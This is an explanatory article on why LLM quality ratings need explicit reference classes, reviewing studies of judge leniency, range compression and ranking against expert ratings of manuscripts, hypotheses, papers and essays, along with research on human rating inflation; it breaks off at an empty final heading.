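# Grounding language model quality judgments in explicit reference classes

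## What a quality rating is measured against

People ask large language models how original an idea is, how good a manuscript is or whether a product will sell. Suppose a writer uploads a first novel, asks for a mark out of ten and gets an 8. The writer can't interpret the mark without knowing whether it compares the novel with all finished drafts, manuscripts sent to literary agents or published novels. An 8 among finished drafts could be a book that no agent would ask to read, while an 8 among published novels would be an unusually strong debut.

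Agents' own figures show roughly how far apart these readings are. Darling Axe's *Literary representation*, a set of estimates that an editing firm collected from agents, includes one from Carlisle K. Webber, who gets about 5,000 queries (short pitches from authors) a year, asks for around fifty full manuscripts and may offer to represent ten of the writers. Suppose Webber chose on quality alone and an 8 meant "better than 80% of the group". If the group were all 5,000 queries, about a thousand would rank above the novel, and Webber would never request it. The same 8 among the fifty requested manuscripts would put the novel at the edge of the ten that get offers. Real agents also choose by genre, timing and taste, so this calculation is rough, but the gap between the two readings is far too large for that to matter.

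A reference class is a population of similar cases, with known quality or outcomes, against which someone judges one case. Nobody can show a model a whole reference class of novels, so in practice it sees a comparison set, meaning particular works drawn from the class. An anchor work is a member of that set whose standing is already known. The base rate is the share of a reference class that has a given outcome, and it moves with the class: on Webber's figures, offers go to 0.2% of queries but to 20% of requested manuscripts. (Which class to use when a case belongs to several is an old problem in statistics.)

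Quality judgments can also be absolute or comparative. An absolute rating scores one work on its own, like the writer's 8. A comparative judgment ranks a work against others that the judge sees at the same time. Comparative judgments make clear what the work was compared with, but by themselves they give only an order. If two manuscripts are both weak, a reader can't tell that from the comparison unless one of them is an anchor work.

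Human raters often make comparisons without being asked to. Heine, Lehman and colleagues, in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*, studied questionnaires on which people rate their own traits and attitudes. They started from the theory that people think about themselves by implicitly comparing themselves with similar others. Experts on culture agreed that East Asians are more collectivistic than North Americans, but the questionnaire scores did not show this. The expected difference grew when the researchers manipulated the group that people compared themselves with. Describing oneself differs from judging literature, and a later paper, *What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?*, calls the effect under-examined. Still, the studies give a reason to doubt that two people who both write "8" mean the same thing.

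An author can find out something about what a human editor compares a manuscript with. In *Why AI Can Never Replace a Human Editor*, Bransford (2026) writes that his clients know he is a former agent who has read tens of thousands of query letters and sold books to publishers, so they can discount his opinion accordingly. He considers a chatbot's feedback "impossible to contextualize" because it averages writing advice of every origin. Bransford edits manuscripts for a living, so he has an interest in the answer, and "impossible" is too strong because a user can specify the comparison in the request. A half-hearted attempt may not help much, though. Futurism, a technology news site, described a novelist who "calibrated" ChatGPT by having it critique *The Fault in Our Stars*, which she counted among the best books of all time, before it scored the first page of her own novel on six factors.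 Her only comparison was a book she placed at the very top of the class, so it gave the model no example of writing that should score a 5.

### Where the model's number comes from

Developers build a chat model in two broad stages. First, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a very large amount of text. Then people compare pairs of answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Developers also add other kinds of training, such as practice on problems whose answers a program can check. Neither of the two main stages ties a novel's rating of 8 out of 10 to a particular population of novels. The text in the first stage contains marks out of ten from teachers, film fans and wine critics, who meant different things by them. The preferences in the second stage only compare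 one answer with another. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of models that grade mathematics, describes pairwise comparisons as central to collecting preferences, and single scores as most important for tasks that need an absolute verdict, such as grading against a rubric.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to evaluate a piece of work. Much of the research on LLM judges is about grading other models' answers, but people also use them on essays, grant applications and fiction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints a typical prompt for an absolute rating. The prompt tells the model that it is an expert evaluator, gives it a question and an answer, and asks for step-by-step reasoning followed by a score from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. It doesn't explain what kind of answer deserves a 3 or a 9. The guide's prompt for comparative judgment shows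 two answers and asks which is better, and in another format the judge also gets a reference answer. Researchers sometimes show a judge a whole list of works at once. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) describes the advantage of comparing pairs as "grounding each evaluated response in the other", which an absolute rating cannot do because the judge sees only one response.

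### Leniency, range compression and poor ranking

Suppose experts score five manuscripts 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. The mean is 5, and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread around the mean, is 2. A model scores the same manuscripts 6, 7, 7, 7 and 8, with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of about 0.63. The correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.95, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship.

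The model's average is two points too high, and it gives the same score to the manuscripts that the experts placed at 4, 5 and 6, yet its correlation with the experts would suggest an excellent judge. The correlation is calculated from each score's distance from its own rater's mean. The experts' distances are −3, −1, 0, 1 and 3, and the model's are −1, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The products of the paired distances add up to 6, and dividing by the square root of 20 × 2 (the two sums of squared distances) gives 0.95. All of the 6 comes from the weakest and strongest manuscripts, so failing to separate the middle three barely lowers the correlation.

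The model in the example makes two errors at once, and people often confuse both of them with a third. Leniency is an average rating above the average that the works deserve by an outside standard. Range compression means that ratings bunch in a narrow band, so that weak and strong works look alike. Ranking accuracy is how well the ratings put works in the right order, whatever their average level. Each can go wrong while the other measures look respectable, as some invented scores for the same five manuscripts make plain:

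| Scores, in the same order of manuscripts | Mean | Standard deviation | Correlation with the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 5 | 2 | |
| The model above: 6, 7, 7, 7, 8 | 7 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Leniency only: 4, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Range compression only: 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 | 5 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Poor ranking only: 4, 8, 5, 2, 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

The judge in the last row has the right average and the right spread, and its scores are worthless.

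Psychologists who study how managers rate employees worked through these distinctions long before there were LLM judges. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, reviewed more than twenty articles and found that the most popular test for leniency was whether the mean rating lay above the midpoint of the scale. They objected that this test assumes average performance falls in the middle of the scale, when employers select and train people so that it will be higher. Similarly, a mean of 7 for a shortlist of prize books may be accurate, and calling it lenient requires an outside standard. Saal and colleagues also found that researchers mostly used the standard deviation to detect range compression, which they call restriction of range, and stressed that ratings can bunch around any point on the scale. A small standard deviation at most suggests range compression, because narrow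 scores would be accurate if the five manuscripts really were about equally good.

How much each error matters depends on what the scores are for. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) had models score British research proposals and judged the results by rank correlation alone, reasoning that model scores are known to run high and that a funder can convert them to the human scale by subtracting and multiplying. That is reasonable for a funder ranking hundreds of proposals, but it doesn't help someone with one novel who wants to know how good it is. Rescaling also cannot separate tied scores. If we rescale the model's scores in the example to match the experts' mean and spread, they become about 1.8, 5, 5, 5 and 8.2, and the three middle manuscripts are still tied.

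These errors also occur separately in real data, and not always in the expected direction. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, found the same pattern as in the example when judges rated single answers with no reference: generous scores, small differences and many ties. But Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, compared twelve judges of student essays and found that their average scores differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, though their correlations with human scores were nearly the same. Eleven of the twelve were harsher than the humans. A judge's spread can also be wider than a human's. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a judge ranked versions of recovered program code much as one human rater did, but the gap it put between the raw and refined versions was 2.8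 times as large. With only one human rater, it is hard to say whether the judge or the human had the size of the gap right.

Exact agreement is a different measure, and it can also mislead. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), the median expert rating for fluency was 5 out of 5 on 86% of 1,600 summaries. A judge that always answered 5 would therefore match the experts 86% of the time, but it could not tell any two summaries apart. Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 matched the experts on only 13% and 25% of the summaries, mostly because they scored lower, but their unrounded scores carried some information about how the summaries ranked. For this reason, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, advises reading correlation and agreement separately.

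### Originality, quality and market prospects

All of this assumes that some fact would make the rating right, and that fact depends on the question people are asking.

A rating of originality compares a work with earlier ones, so its reference class depends on the date. The same manuscript could be original in one decade and stale in the next. Good prose doesn't show whether a novel is original, and a judge can evaluate prose very well and still overrate a novel's originality because it doesn't know about an earlier book that did the same thing.

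Quality is relative to a standard, and people dispute the standard. Thelwall and colleagues say that grant proposals have no gold standard of correct scores. Experts from rival schools of thought may mark the same proposal differently, and in their data individual reviewers' scores correlated with one another at only about 0.24. They argue that waiting for the projects' outcomes would not resolve this, since a sound idea for a vaccine can fail because of unforeseeable side effects. Narayanan (2026) shows in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* that agreement depends heavily on which humans are chosen. One judge's scores for a set of 1,600 summaries correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, and at 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers, who are members of the public paid per task. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so they seem to have been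 applying a different standard fairly consistently rather than rating carelessly. In the five-manuscript example, then, "two points too high" means too high by the standard of those particular experts. A panel of ordinary readers might have produced a different mean and even a different order.

Anyone can later check a judgment of market prospects against an outcome, such as whether an agent offered to represent the author or how many copies the book sold. Published figures supply base rates for some of these outcomes. *Inside a literary agent's mailbox* (Kellogg, 2010) reported that Bransford received 327 queries in one week and asked to see four manuscripts, a little over 1%. For specialized nonfiction, *How many clients does a literary agent actually have?* (Not So Secret Agent) reports upwards of 500 approaches a year and eight new clients in 2025. Numbers like these make it possible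 to test a forecast for calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and the frequencies later observed. If a model tells many authors that they have a 10% chance of a request, about one in ten of them should get one. Counting correct answers is not an adequate test, because a forecaster who said "no" to all 327 authors would have been right 323 times without helping anyone choose between manuscripts.

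A checkable outcome tests only the market forecast. Of the queries in Bransford's mailbox that week, 73 were for young adult books, and as Kellogg remarked, he could say yes to only so many of them, however good they were.

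## How model ratings compare with expert ratings

Checking a judge for leniency, range compression and poor ranking requires a set of works that experts have already rated. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, built an unusually large one by writing to scientists who had recently posted preprints (papers shared online before journal review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A model extracted each paper's puzzle, background and hypotheses. The researchers then gave only the puzzle and background to 26 language models, which proposed their own hypotheses. Each scientist received five of these and rated them from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue them. After removing careless responses, the researchers had 25,139 usable sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

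Three LLM judges scored the same hypotheses with the same rubric and scale: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini Deep Research, which can search the web. No judge's scores had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' scores on any dimension. The judges did best on the probability that a hypothesis was true, and o4-mini Deep Research did best overall. The judges' scores bunched in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists rated weak ideas harshly. Explicitly encouraging the judges to use extreme scores raised the standard deviation of their scores by only 0.33 on the 1 to 9 scale.

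The judges also scored the authors' own hypotheses for novelty, and both gave the AI-generated ones higher scores. DeepSeek R1 gave the AI hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the authors' 6.20, while Gemini gave them 6.67 and 4.36. The scientists did not rate their own hypotheses, so there is no expert figure for the true gap. But Gemini's gap is about twice as large as DeepSeek's, so at least one of them must be wrong about its size. Gemini's 4.36 is also below the midpoint of the scale, which shows that this judge could give low scores to a whole group of ideas, in this case the ones that working scientists had chosen to study.

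To test ranking more directly, Bao and colleagues took 5,000 pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated differently and checked whether each judge favored the one the scientist had rated higher. When the judges scored the two hypotheses separately, their accuracy on novelty was 30% to 43%, worse than chance, probably because bunched scores produce many ties and a tie doesn't pick a winner. When the judges saw both hypotheses and chose between them, accuracy rose to between 53% and 61% across novelty, feasibility and probability, but their choices shifted when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning.

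The researchers also trained their own judge from an open model, Qwen3-14B. It is a reward model, meaning it learns to give scores from examples of what people prefer. Their method, Bradley–Terry, gives each hypothesis a score *s* and sets the probability that an expert prefers A to B at 1/(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the scientists' choices, and it requires a wider lead where the scientist's two ratings were further apart.

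The biology version picked the hypothesis the scientist preferred 69% of the time on novelty, 62% on feasibility and 67% on probability, compared with 49%, 53% and 55% for the best ready-made reward model. Its advantage is much smaller over o4-mini, which reached 61%, 59% and 61% across all fields when choosing between two hypotheses directly. Training on expert preferences therefore helps, but a good part of the improvement over ordinary judges comes from avoiding tied scores.

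Two features of the survey could make the judges look worse than they are. The scientists knew that an AI had written the hypotheses, which may have lowered their ratings and so exaggerated the judges' leniency. They also rated a hypothesis as less novel when it resembled their own work. A judge given only the puzzle and the background can't account for what the scientist had already thought of.

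### Peer review of conference papers

ICLR and NeurIPS, two large machine-learning conferences, publish reviewers' scores on the website OpenReview, and several groups have asked models to score the same papers. In *Pre-review to Peer review*, Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025) tested nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, on a collection of about 28,000 papers. They reported that the models scored papers 3 to 5 points higher than human reviewers did on a 10-point scale.

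Their own tables don't support that figure as an average. When the models read full papers, the mean absolute error ran from 2.1 points for GPT-OSS-120B to 3.4 for Llama 3.3 70B. This measure counts every miss as positive, whether the model scored too high or too low, so no model can have inflated scores by more than 3.4 points on average.

The reported range fits weak papers better than strong ones. The models missed by about 4.5 to 6.2 points on papers that humans scored 3 or less, and by about 0.6 to 1 point on papers that humans scored 7 or more. Much of this contrast would arise even if a judge gave every paper an 8, which would be 6 points too high for a paper that deserved a 2 but exactly right for one that deserved an 8. The models came fairly close to doing this, with averages between 7.6 and 9.0 and a correlation of only about 0.15 with the reviewers' scores. They also rated their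 own confidence at 8 or 9 out of 10, whether or not they were close to the human score.

Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, found a smaller gap with a newer model. GPT-5-mini gave 1,441 papers from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022 an average score of 6.86, against 5.70 from the human reviewers. The model again raised the scores of weak papers most. It scored ICLR papers with a human average of 3.5 about 2.5 points higher than the reviewers did, and those with an average of 7.5 about a third of a point lower. This was even though the prompt included an anchor paper for each possible score, chosen because all its human reviewers had agreed on that score. Without the anchor papers, the model gave more 8s.

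GPT-5-mini gave a score of 5 or higher to 479 of 500 papers that ICLR had rejected. Zhu and colleagues treated 5 as the minimum score for acceptance, but ICLR allowed only the scores 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, so a paper fell below that minimum only if the model gave it a 1 or a 3. A score of 5 for a rejected paper may therefore have been only slightly too high.

Sorting papers by their human scores is also a problem because the lowest-scoring papers include some that happened to get harsh reviewers, and a second group of humans would have scored those papers higher too. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) dealt with this by setting aside one human review of each paper, sorting the papers by that review and comparing only the others. They used word frequencies to detect reviews that people wrote with a model's help. On papers where the set-aside score was 3 or less, these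 reviews averaged 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than fully human ones. The difference disappeared on good papers.

Reviews that GPT-4o wrote by itself were much less informative. Almost all of its scores for ICLR 2025 papers fell between 6 and 7, and its averages hardly rose with the quality of the papers, while the human reviewers' averages did. This is strong evidence of range compression. On human-written papers, GPT-4o's scores averaged 1.6 points higher than the reviewers'. People who used a model's help evidently changed its verdicts or used it only to write up opinions they already held.

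Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with newer models, running AI reviewers on 60 papers from ICLR 2026. The reviewers built on GPT-5.1 gave an average score of 7.3, those built on Claude gave 6.1, and humans gave 4.3. The AI scores correlated with one another at 0.49 but with human scores at only 0.15. Agreement between two models is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

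They also tested which scores better predicted whether ICLR accepted a paper, using 8,015 papers that had at least one human review and at least one review that a detector labeled as AI-generated. Averaged human scores reached an AUC of 0.822, and averaged AI scores reached 0.710. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting as half, so random guessing would get 0.5.

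The AI reviews predicted which papers would be accepted, though less well than the human reviews did. The comparison may somewhat favor the humans, because the people deciding on acceptance could read the reviews and may have trusted the human ones more. Acceptance also depends partly on the human scores, so it isn't an independent check on a paper's quality.

### How noisy the human scores are

All these comparisons treat expert scores as the standard, but experts often disagree. In a NeurIPS experiment that Zhu and colleagues cite, two committees judged the same papers, and one would have rejected about 57% of the papers the other accepted. Bao and colleagues checked 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences and found that independent reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better only 61% of the time. Their reward model exceeded that figure, and o4-mini roughly matched it when choosing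 between hypotheses directly. But ranking hypotheses from one scientist's list is a different task from ranking conference papers, so this doesn't show that either model is as good as a reviewer.

Noise in expert ratings limits how closely a model's ratings can correlate with them. The ratings of the British grant reviewers discussed earlier correlated with one another at about 0.24. If the reviewers' errors are independent, a judge that knew the true quality of every proposal would correlate with a single reviewer at only √0.24, or about 0.49. Compared with that ceiling, a correlation of 0.35 would look respectable and 0.15 would still look poor. The ceiling is higher when researchers average several reviewers' ratings, as most of the conference studies do, and it may be different for scientific hypotheses.

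Noise also makes human scores vary more than the quality of the works does. Under the same assumption, true quality would vary only about half as much as one reviewer's scores, so a judge whose scores have half a reviewer's spread might have the correct spread. The flat scores that Sharma and colleagues found are therefore better evidence of compression than a small standard deviation would be. Random noise doesn't explain the leniency, however, because it raises some scores and lowers others, and mostly cancels out in an average.

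Model scores can also be compared with citations. On papers with citation records, Akella and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B's scores correlated with citations after five years at 0.21, against 0.14 for the human scores. Both correlations are weak, and papers can earn citations for a popular topic as well as for good work. But even when a model's scores differ from reviewers' scores, they may reflect qualities that other researchers later find useful.

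### Ratings of published research

British universities have to rate their own research before the Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment that scores work from one star to four. In *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores*, Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues (2026) obtained one department's private ratings of 58 journal articles and had ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash score each article 30 times under the framework's guidelines.

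The models' ratings fell within a narrow part of the scale. When Gemini read the articles as PDFs, it answered "3" in 1,657 of 1,740 attempts (95%). ChatGPT varied more, but when it read full texts its average for an article never fell below 2.89, even though the department had used all four levels. It is harder to tell whether the models were lenient. Staff had submitted what they considered their best work, and the researchers had converted the department's informal ratings into numbers, so the two averages are not directly comparable.

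Even so, the averaged scores correlated moderately with the department's ratings. Averaging works because the rare scores other than 3 contain information. An article that gets twenty-eight 3s and two 4s averages 3.07, while one that gets twenty-nine 3s and a single 2 averages 2.97. A single score of 3 for each would not have separated them. Thelwall's earlier studies also found that the scores were high and bunched together but still produced a usable ranking. Langfeldt and colleagues conclude that a score such as 3.05 means almost nothing until someone converts it into a position among other articles.

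The models scored articles about as well from the title and abstract as from the full text, which led the researchers to call the models' scores guesses rather than evaluations. The department's reviewer thought the results of one low-rated article might be useful where the study took place but not beyond. Gemini noted some limits on how far the results would generalize but still praised the article's "international excellence".

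Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for post-publication peer review*, used a different kind of expert verdict. On the website H1 Connect, biomedical researchers recommend articles they consider noteworthy. Wu and colleagues mixed articles that had at least three recommendations with articles from the same journal issues that had none, and asked models to identify the recommended ones by reading the abstracts. Without examples, most models recommended too many articles. GPT-5 did best, with 68.5% correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite recommended too few and got 54% correct, barely more than the 53% it would have got by recommending everything.

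Some of the apparent generosity may not be an error, because an article without a recommendation might be a good one that no expert on the site picked. A second test avoids that problem by using only recommended articles, which experts had marked as good, very good or exceptional. Without examples, the models' rankings of these articles correlated only weakly with the experts' rankings, from 0.07 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.24 for GPT-5. Training GPT-4o-mini on thousands of expert ratings raised its correlation to 0.36, which is still weak.

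### Judges that score below the experts

Not every study finds that models rate papers higher than experts do. *Are Large Language Models Better Peer-Reviewers Than Humans?*, by Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues, compares human and model ratings of 400 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS between 2021 and 2024, half of them accepted and half rejected. On the ICLR papers, the human average was 5.70, while GPT-4o mini averaged 5.53, Gemini 2.0 Flash 4.50 and Gemini 1.5 Flash 4.38. On the NeurIPS papers, both Gemini models again averaged about half a point below the humans, and GPT-4o mini averaged less than a tenth of a point above them.

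These models were not lenient, but they had trouble telling good papers from bad ones. Human scores for accepted and rejected papers differed significantly in all eight conference years, while the models' scores for the two groups did not differ significantly in 15 of 24 comparisons. Bonifazi and colleagues describe the models' scores as bunched. At ICLR, all three models' scores had a smaller standard deviation than the human scores, but at NeurIPS the two Gemini models' scores had a slightly larger one. The human figures there are averages over several reviewers, which reduces their spread, so the models' scores would probably look more bunched if compared with single human reviews.

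Language models can be much more severe when they grade essays. Most of the judges that Sunkavalli compared were harsher than human raters. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested five open-weight models on about 40,000 essays from three sets and also found them harsher than human raters. One set contains persuasive essays by American school students, each given a single overall score. The other two contain essays by people learning English, scored separately on traits such as grammar and organization. The table shows the average difference from the human score for three of the models. In each cell, the first number is for a prompt with only the scale and the names of any traits, and the second is for a prompt with the full rubric.

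| Model | School students, overall score (1–6) | English learners, six traits (1–5) | English learners, three traits (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.39 / −0.05 | −0.66 / −0.83 | −0.19 / −0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.62 / −0.34 | −1.06 / −1.04 | −0.39 / −0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −1.47 / −0.68 | −1.57 / −1.49 | −1.33 / −1.49 |

Every difference is negative, but the severity varied by trait. With the short prompt, Llama 3.1 70B's scores were more than a point too low on grammar, almost right on how well an essay held together, and slightly too high on content in the last set. The model's scores also had a smaller spread than the human scores on every trait. On the school essays, for example, the standard deviation was 0.72 with the short prompt, against 1.01 for the human scores. This severe judge's scores were therefore compressed, as the generous judges' scores were.

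### What decides the direction

Model generation doesn't explain why some models mark papers up and others mark them down. The Gemini models that marked papers down in the study by Bonifazi and colleagues are older than GPT-5.1, which marked them up. But GPT-4o, from the same period as those Gemini models, also gave generous ratings. Newer models may rank papers somewhat better, as GPT-5 did on the biomedical articles, without being any less lenient.

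The same model can also be too lenient on one task and too strict on another. GPT-OSS-120B scored conference papers well above human reviewers and scored essays well below human raters. GPT-4o erred in both directions at a single conference. When Sharma and colleagues gave it the human reviews of 230 ICLR papers and asked it to decide on acceptance, it accepted 19%, while the conference had accepted 46.5%. The conference had accepted every paper that GPT-4o did, so the model's only errors were rejections. As a reviewer, however, it would have accepted many weak papers. On this evidence, a model's leniency depends on the task.

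The prompt partly explains this. Bonifazi and colleagues told their models to act as rigorous reviewers and to accept papers at the conference's usual rate. Half the papers in their sample had been accepted, but the usual rate was lower, at least at ICLR 2023, where about 41% of the papers in Zhu and colleagues' count were accepted. A model that followed the instruction would therefore have been too strict for that sample. But a more detailed prompt doesn't always shift scores in the same direction. In the table above, the full rubric made Llama 3.1 70B more lenient on the school essays and harsher on both sets of learners' essays.

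The choice of papers affects how generous a model seems because it changes the human average. The simulation by Baumann and colleagues used 60 papers chosen at random from all ICLR 2026 submissions, and humans gave those papers 4.3 on average. Bonifazi and colleagues chose equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, and the human average for their ICLR papers was 5.7. A judge that gave every paper a 6 would seem 1.7 points too generous in the first sample but only 0.3 in the second. Sampling can't fully explain the gaps between model and human ratings, though, because Zhu and colleagues also had a human average of 5.7, on papers from the same two conferences, and their model's average rating was more than a point higher.

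There is less evidence on how the rating scale affects the results. Sharma and colleagues used the same basic prompt for three conferences with different scales. GPT-4o rated human-written papers, most of which had already been through selection, 0.71 points too high on ICLR's 1 to 10 scale, 0.38 on NeurIPS's 1 to 6 scale and 0.76 on the 1 to 5 scale of ICML, another machine-learning conference. These errors are about 8%, 8% and 19% of the available range. The papers and reviewing guidelines also differed, so the scale may not be the cause.

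For the essays, Kucia and colleagues suggest that the models may have used the wrong comparison group. Their prompts didn't mention the writers' age, education or first language, which human raters routinely allow for. Without that information, a model may compare a learner's grammar with a fluent native speaker's and mark it down. This would fit the results, since the models were harshest on grammar and conventions, where learners differ most from native writers. The researchers did not test this explanation by adding those details to the prompts.

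All of these results come from models older than the strongest ones of late 2026. The newest model named in any of the studies, GPT-5.1, was among the most generous raters.

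## Why human ratings rise and bunch together

Managers who grade their staff also tend to give high scores that bunch together. *When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026) compiles published figures from firms that use five-point scales, including a survey of 63 Fortune 100 companies. Managers very rarely gave either of the two lowest grades, and the most common grade was the middle one or the one above it.

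High ratings may not be entirely due to leniency, since employers select and train their staff, as Saal and colleagues pointed out. Firms often have no objective record of performance to settle the question.

### Concern for the person rated

*Favoritism in Organizations* (Prendergast and Topel, 1996) explains distorted ratings without assuming that supervisors misjudge anyone. In its model, the rating affects the worker's pay, and the supervisor cares about that pay as well as their own. The firm has some information of its own about the worker, and it cuts the supervisor's pay when the rating strays from that information. Suppose each rating point raises the worker's pay by *t*, and the supervisor values a dollar of the worker's pay at *η*. Inflating the rating by *b* points is then worth *ηtb* to the supervisor, but it adds ½*λb*² to the expected penalty, where *λ* is the firm's strictness.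 The supervisor does best by inflating the rating by *b* = *ηt*/*λ* points.

Suppose a supervisor values a dollar of the worker's pay at 20 cents, each point earns the worker $10, and *λ* is 1. The supervisor will add two points. If the firm doubles the pay tied to the rating, the supervisor will add four points. If it also doubles the penalty, the supervisor will add only two again.

Prendergast and Topel were studying favoritism, so they let *η* be negative for workers the supervisor dislikes and assumed that it averages zero. Some workers then gain and others lose, but the average rating doesn't rise. The model produces leniency only if supervisors, on average, wish their workers well.

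In the model, ratings are compressed for a different reason. A supervisor sees a worker's performance imperfectly, so the best estimate lies between what the supervisor saw and what they expected. If they expected 50 and give the two equal weight, a worker who seemed to perform at 80 gets 65 and one who seemed to perform at 20 gets 35. The 60-point gap shrinks to 30, even though the supervisor has used poor information sensibly.

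Kusterer and Sliwka (2023), in *Social Preferences and the Informativeness of Subjective Performance Evaluations*, tested these ideas in an online experiment where they knew the true performance. They paid 780 people to type out text from hard-to-read images, ten pages of ten images each. Other participants acted as supervisors. Each supervisor saw one worker's results on either one page or four, and estimated the percentage of all the images that the worker had typed correctly. In some groups the rating set a bonus of up to $2 for the worker, and in some the supervisor earned more for an accurate rating. These are the averages for supervisors who saw one page:

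| Pay scheme | True performance (%) | Average rating (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus, no reward for accuracy | 42.6 | 43.2 |
| Reward for accuracy only | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| Bonus for the worker only | 42.8 | 51.5 |
| Both | 42.4 | 46.7 |

Supervisors were accurate on average until the worker's money depended on them, and then they added more than eight points. Paying for accuracy removed about two thirds of that leniency. All the supervisors had a chart on their screens showing how the 780 workers had performed, with the average marked as 42.5%, so they inflated their ratings with the whole reference class in front of them. (A language model that Rilke and Sliwka gave the same information was not lenient, with or without the bonus.)

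In this experiment, the bonus led supervisors to rate more leniently but didn't noticeably compress their ratings. The compression came from seeing too little of the work. When a bonus was at stake, an extra ten points of observed performance raised the rating by about five points if the supervisor had seen one page and by about seven if they had seen four. The average rating was almost the same in both cases.

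Kusterer and Sliwka measured how generous each supervisor was by asking them to divide money with a randomly chosen worker. Contrary to their prediction, they found no sign that generous supervisors responded more strongly to the bonus than others did. Generous supervisors spent longer on the task, and their ratings were more accurate on average. The researchers suggest that even fairly selfish supervisors will inflate a rating when it costs them nothing, as in the groups with no reward for accuracy.

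### How ratings rise over time

None of this explains why ratings would keep going up. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied an online marketplace where employers hire freelancers and then rate them from one to five stars. The average rating rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of contracts with a perfect five rose from 33% to 85%. Ratings also rose in the four other marketplaces they had data on.

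To check whether the freelancers had simply improved, Filippas and colleagues compared the public ratings with private ones from the same employers. The platform collected the private ratings for a time and promised not to show them to workers or other employers. Over nine months the private ratings fell while the public ratings of the same contracts rose slightly. Among employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% gave four stars or more in public.

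The written reviews covered a much longer period. The researchers trained a program on early reviews to predict star ratings from the text, then applied it to later ones. Actual ratings rose from 3.96 to 4.86, but predicted ratings reached only 4.25. By this measure, 0.29 of the 0.90-star increase could reflect real improvement, and the other 0.61, about 68%, was inflation. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

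The exact share is uncertain. *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), an earlier version of the study, attributed at least 35–45% of the rise to lower standards. The later figure could be too low, because written praise can inflate too. If employers now write "great" where they once wrote "good", the program counts the change as an improvement in the work.

Filippas and colleagues explain the rise as a feedback loop. Suppose most freelancers have four stars, and one does a slightly disappointing job. Three stars would be fair, but the employer gives four because a three would lose the freelancer future work. As other employers do the same, three-star ratings become rare and the average goes up. People looking for a freelancer then take three stars as a sign of serious trouble and begin to have doubts about four. Satisfied employers who would once have given four stars now give five to avoid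 harming the freelancer. As the share of contracts with five stars grew from a third to 85%, a four went from an ordinary score to one in the bottom 15%.

Their mathematical model captures only part of this. It has just two scores, good and bad, and an employer lies about bad work when the share of the worker's harm that the employer feels outweighs the satisfaction of being honest. But as more employers lie, the next employer learns less from a good score, so the penalty for a bad one shrinks. In the researchers' numerical example, the penalty is half as large when nobody is honest as when everybody is. The loop therefore seems to need a scale with scores in between, whose meaning can change.

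The best evidence that employers were trying to protect workers comes from March 2015, when the platform began publishing each worker's average private rating. It updated the average only after five new ratings, so that workers couldn't tell who had given which. Private ratings started rising at once, while the tone of the written reviews changed little. The employers were still anonymous, so fear of angry workers probably doesn't explain the rise. Filippas and colleagues mention another possibility, that workers began telling employers how much the private rating mattered. The immediate effect was small, around a tenth of a point on a ten-point scale, but the gap between ratings and reviews kept widening.

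Rising university grades could also reflect either improvement or inflation. Filippas and colleagues compare their findings with the conjecture that student work of the same quality now earns a higher grade than it used to. The same loop could operate there. Once most job applicants have As, a B looks like a warning to employers, and teachers know this when they grade decent work. But rising grades don't prove inflation, because students may have become better prepared. In the marketplace study, the researchers could separate the two explanations because employers had left a second record of their opinions. A similar test for grades would be to have today's teachers mark old exam papers without knowing when students wrote them.

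### Changing what the top score means

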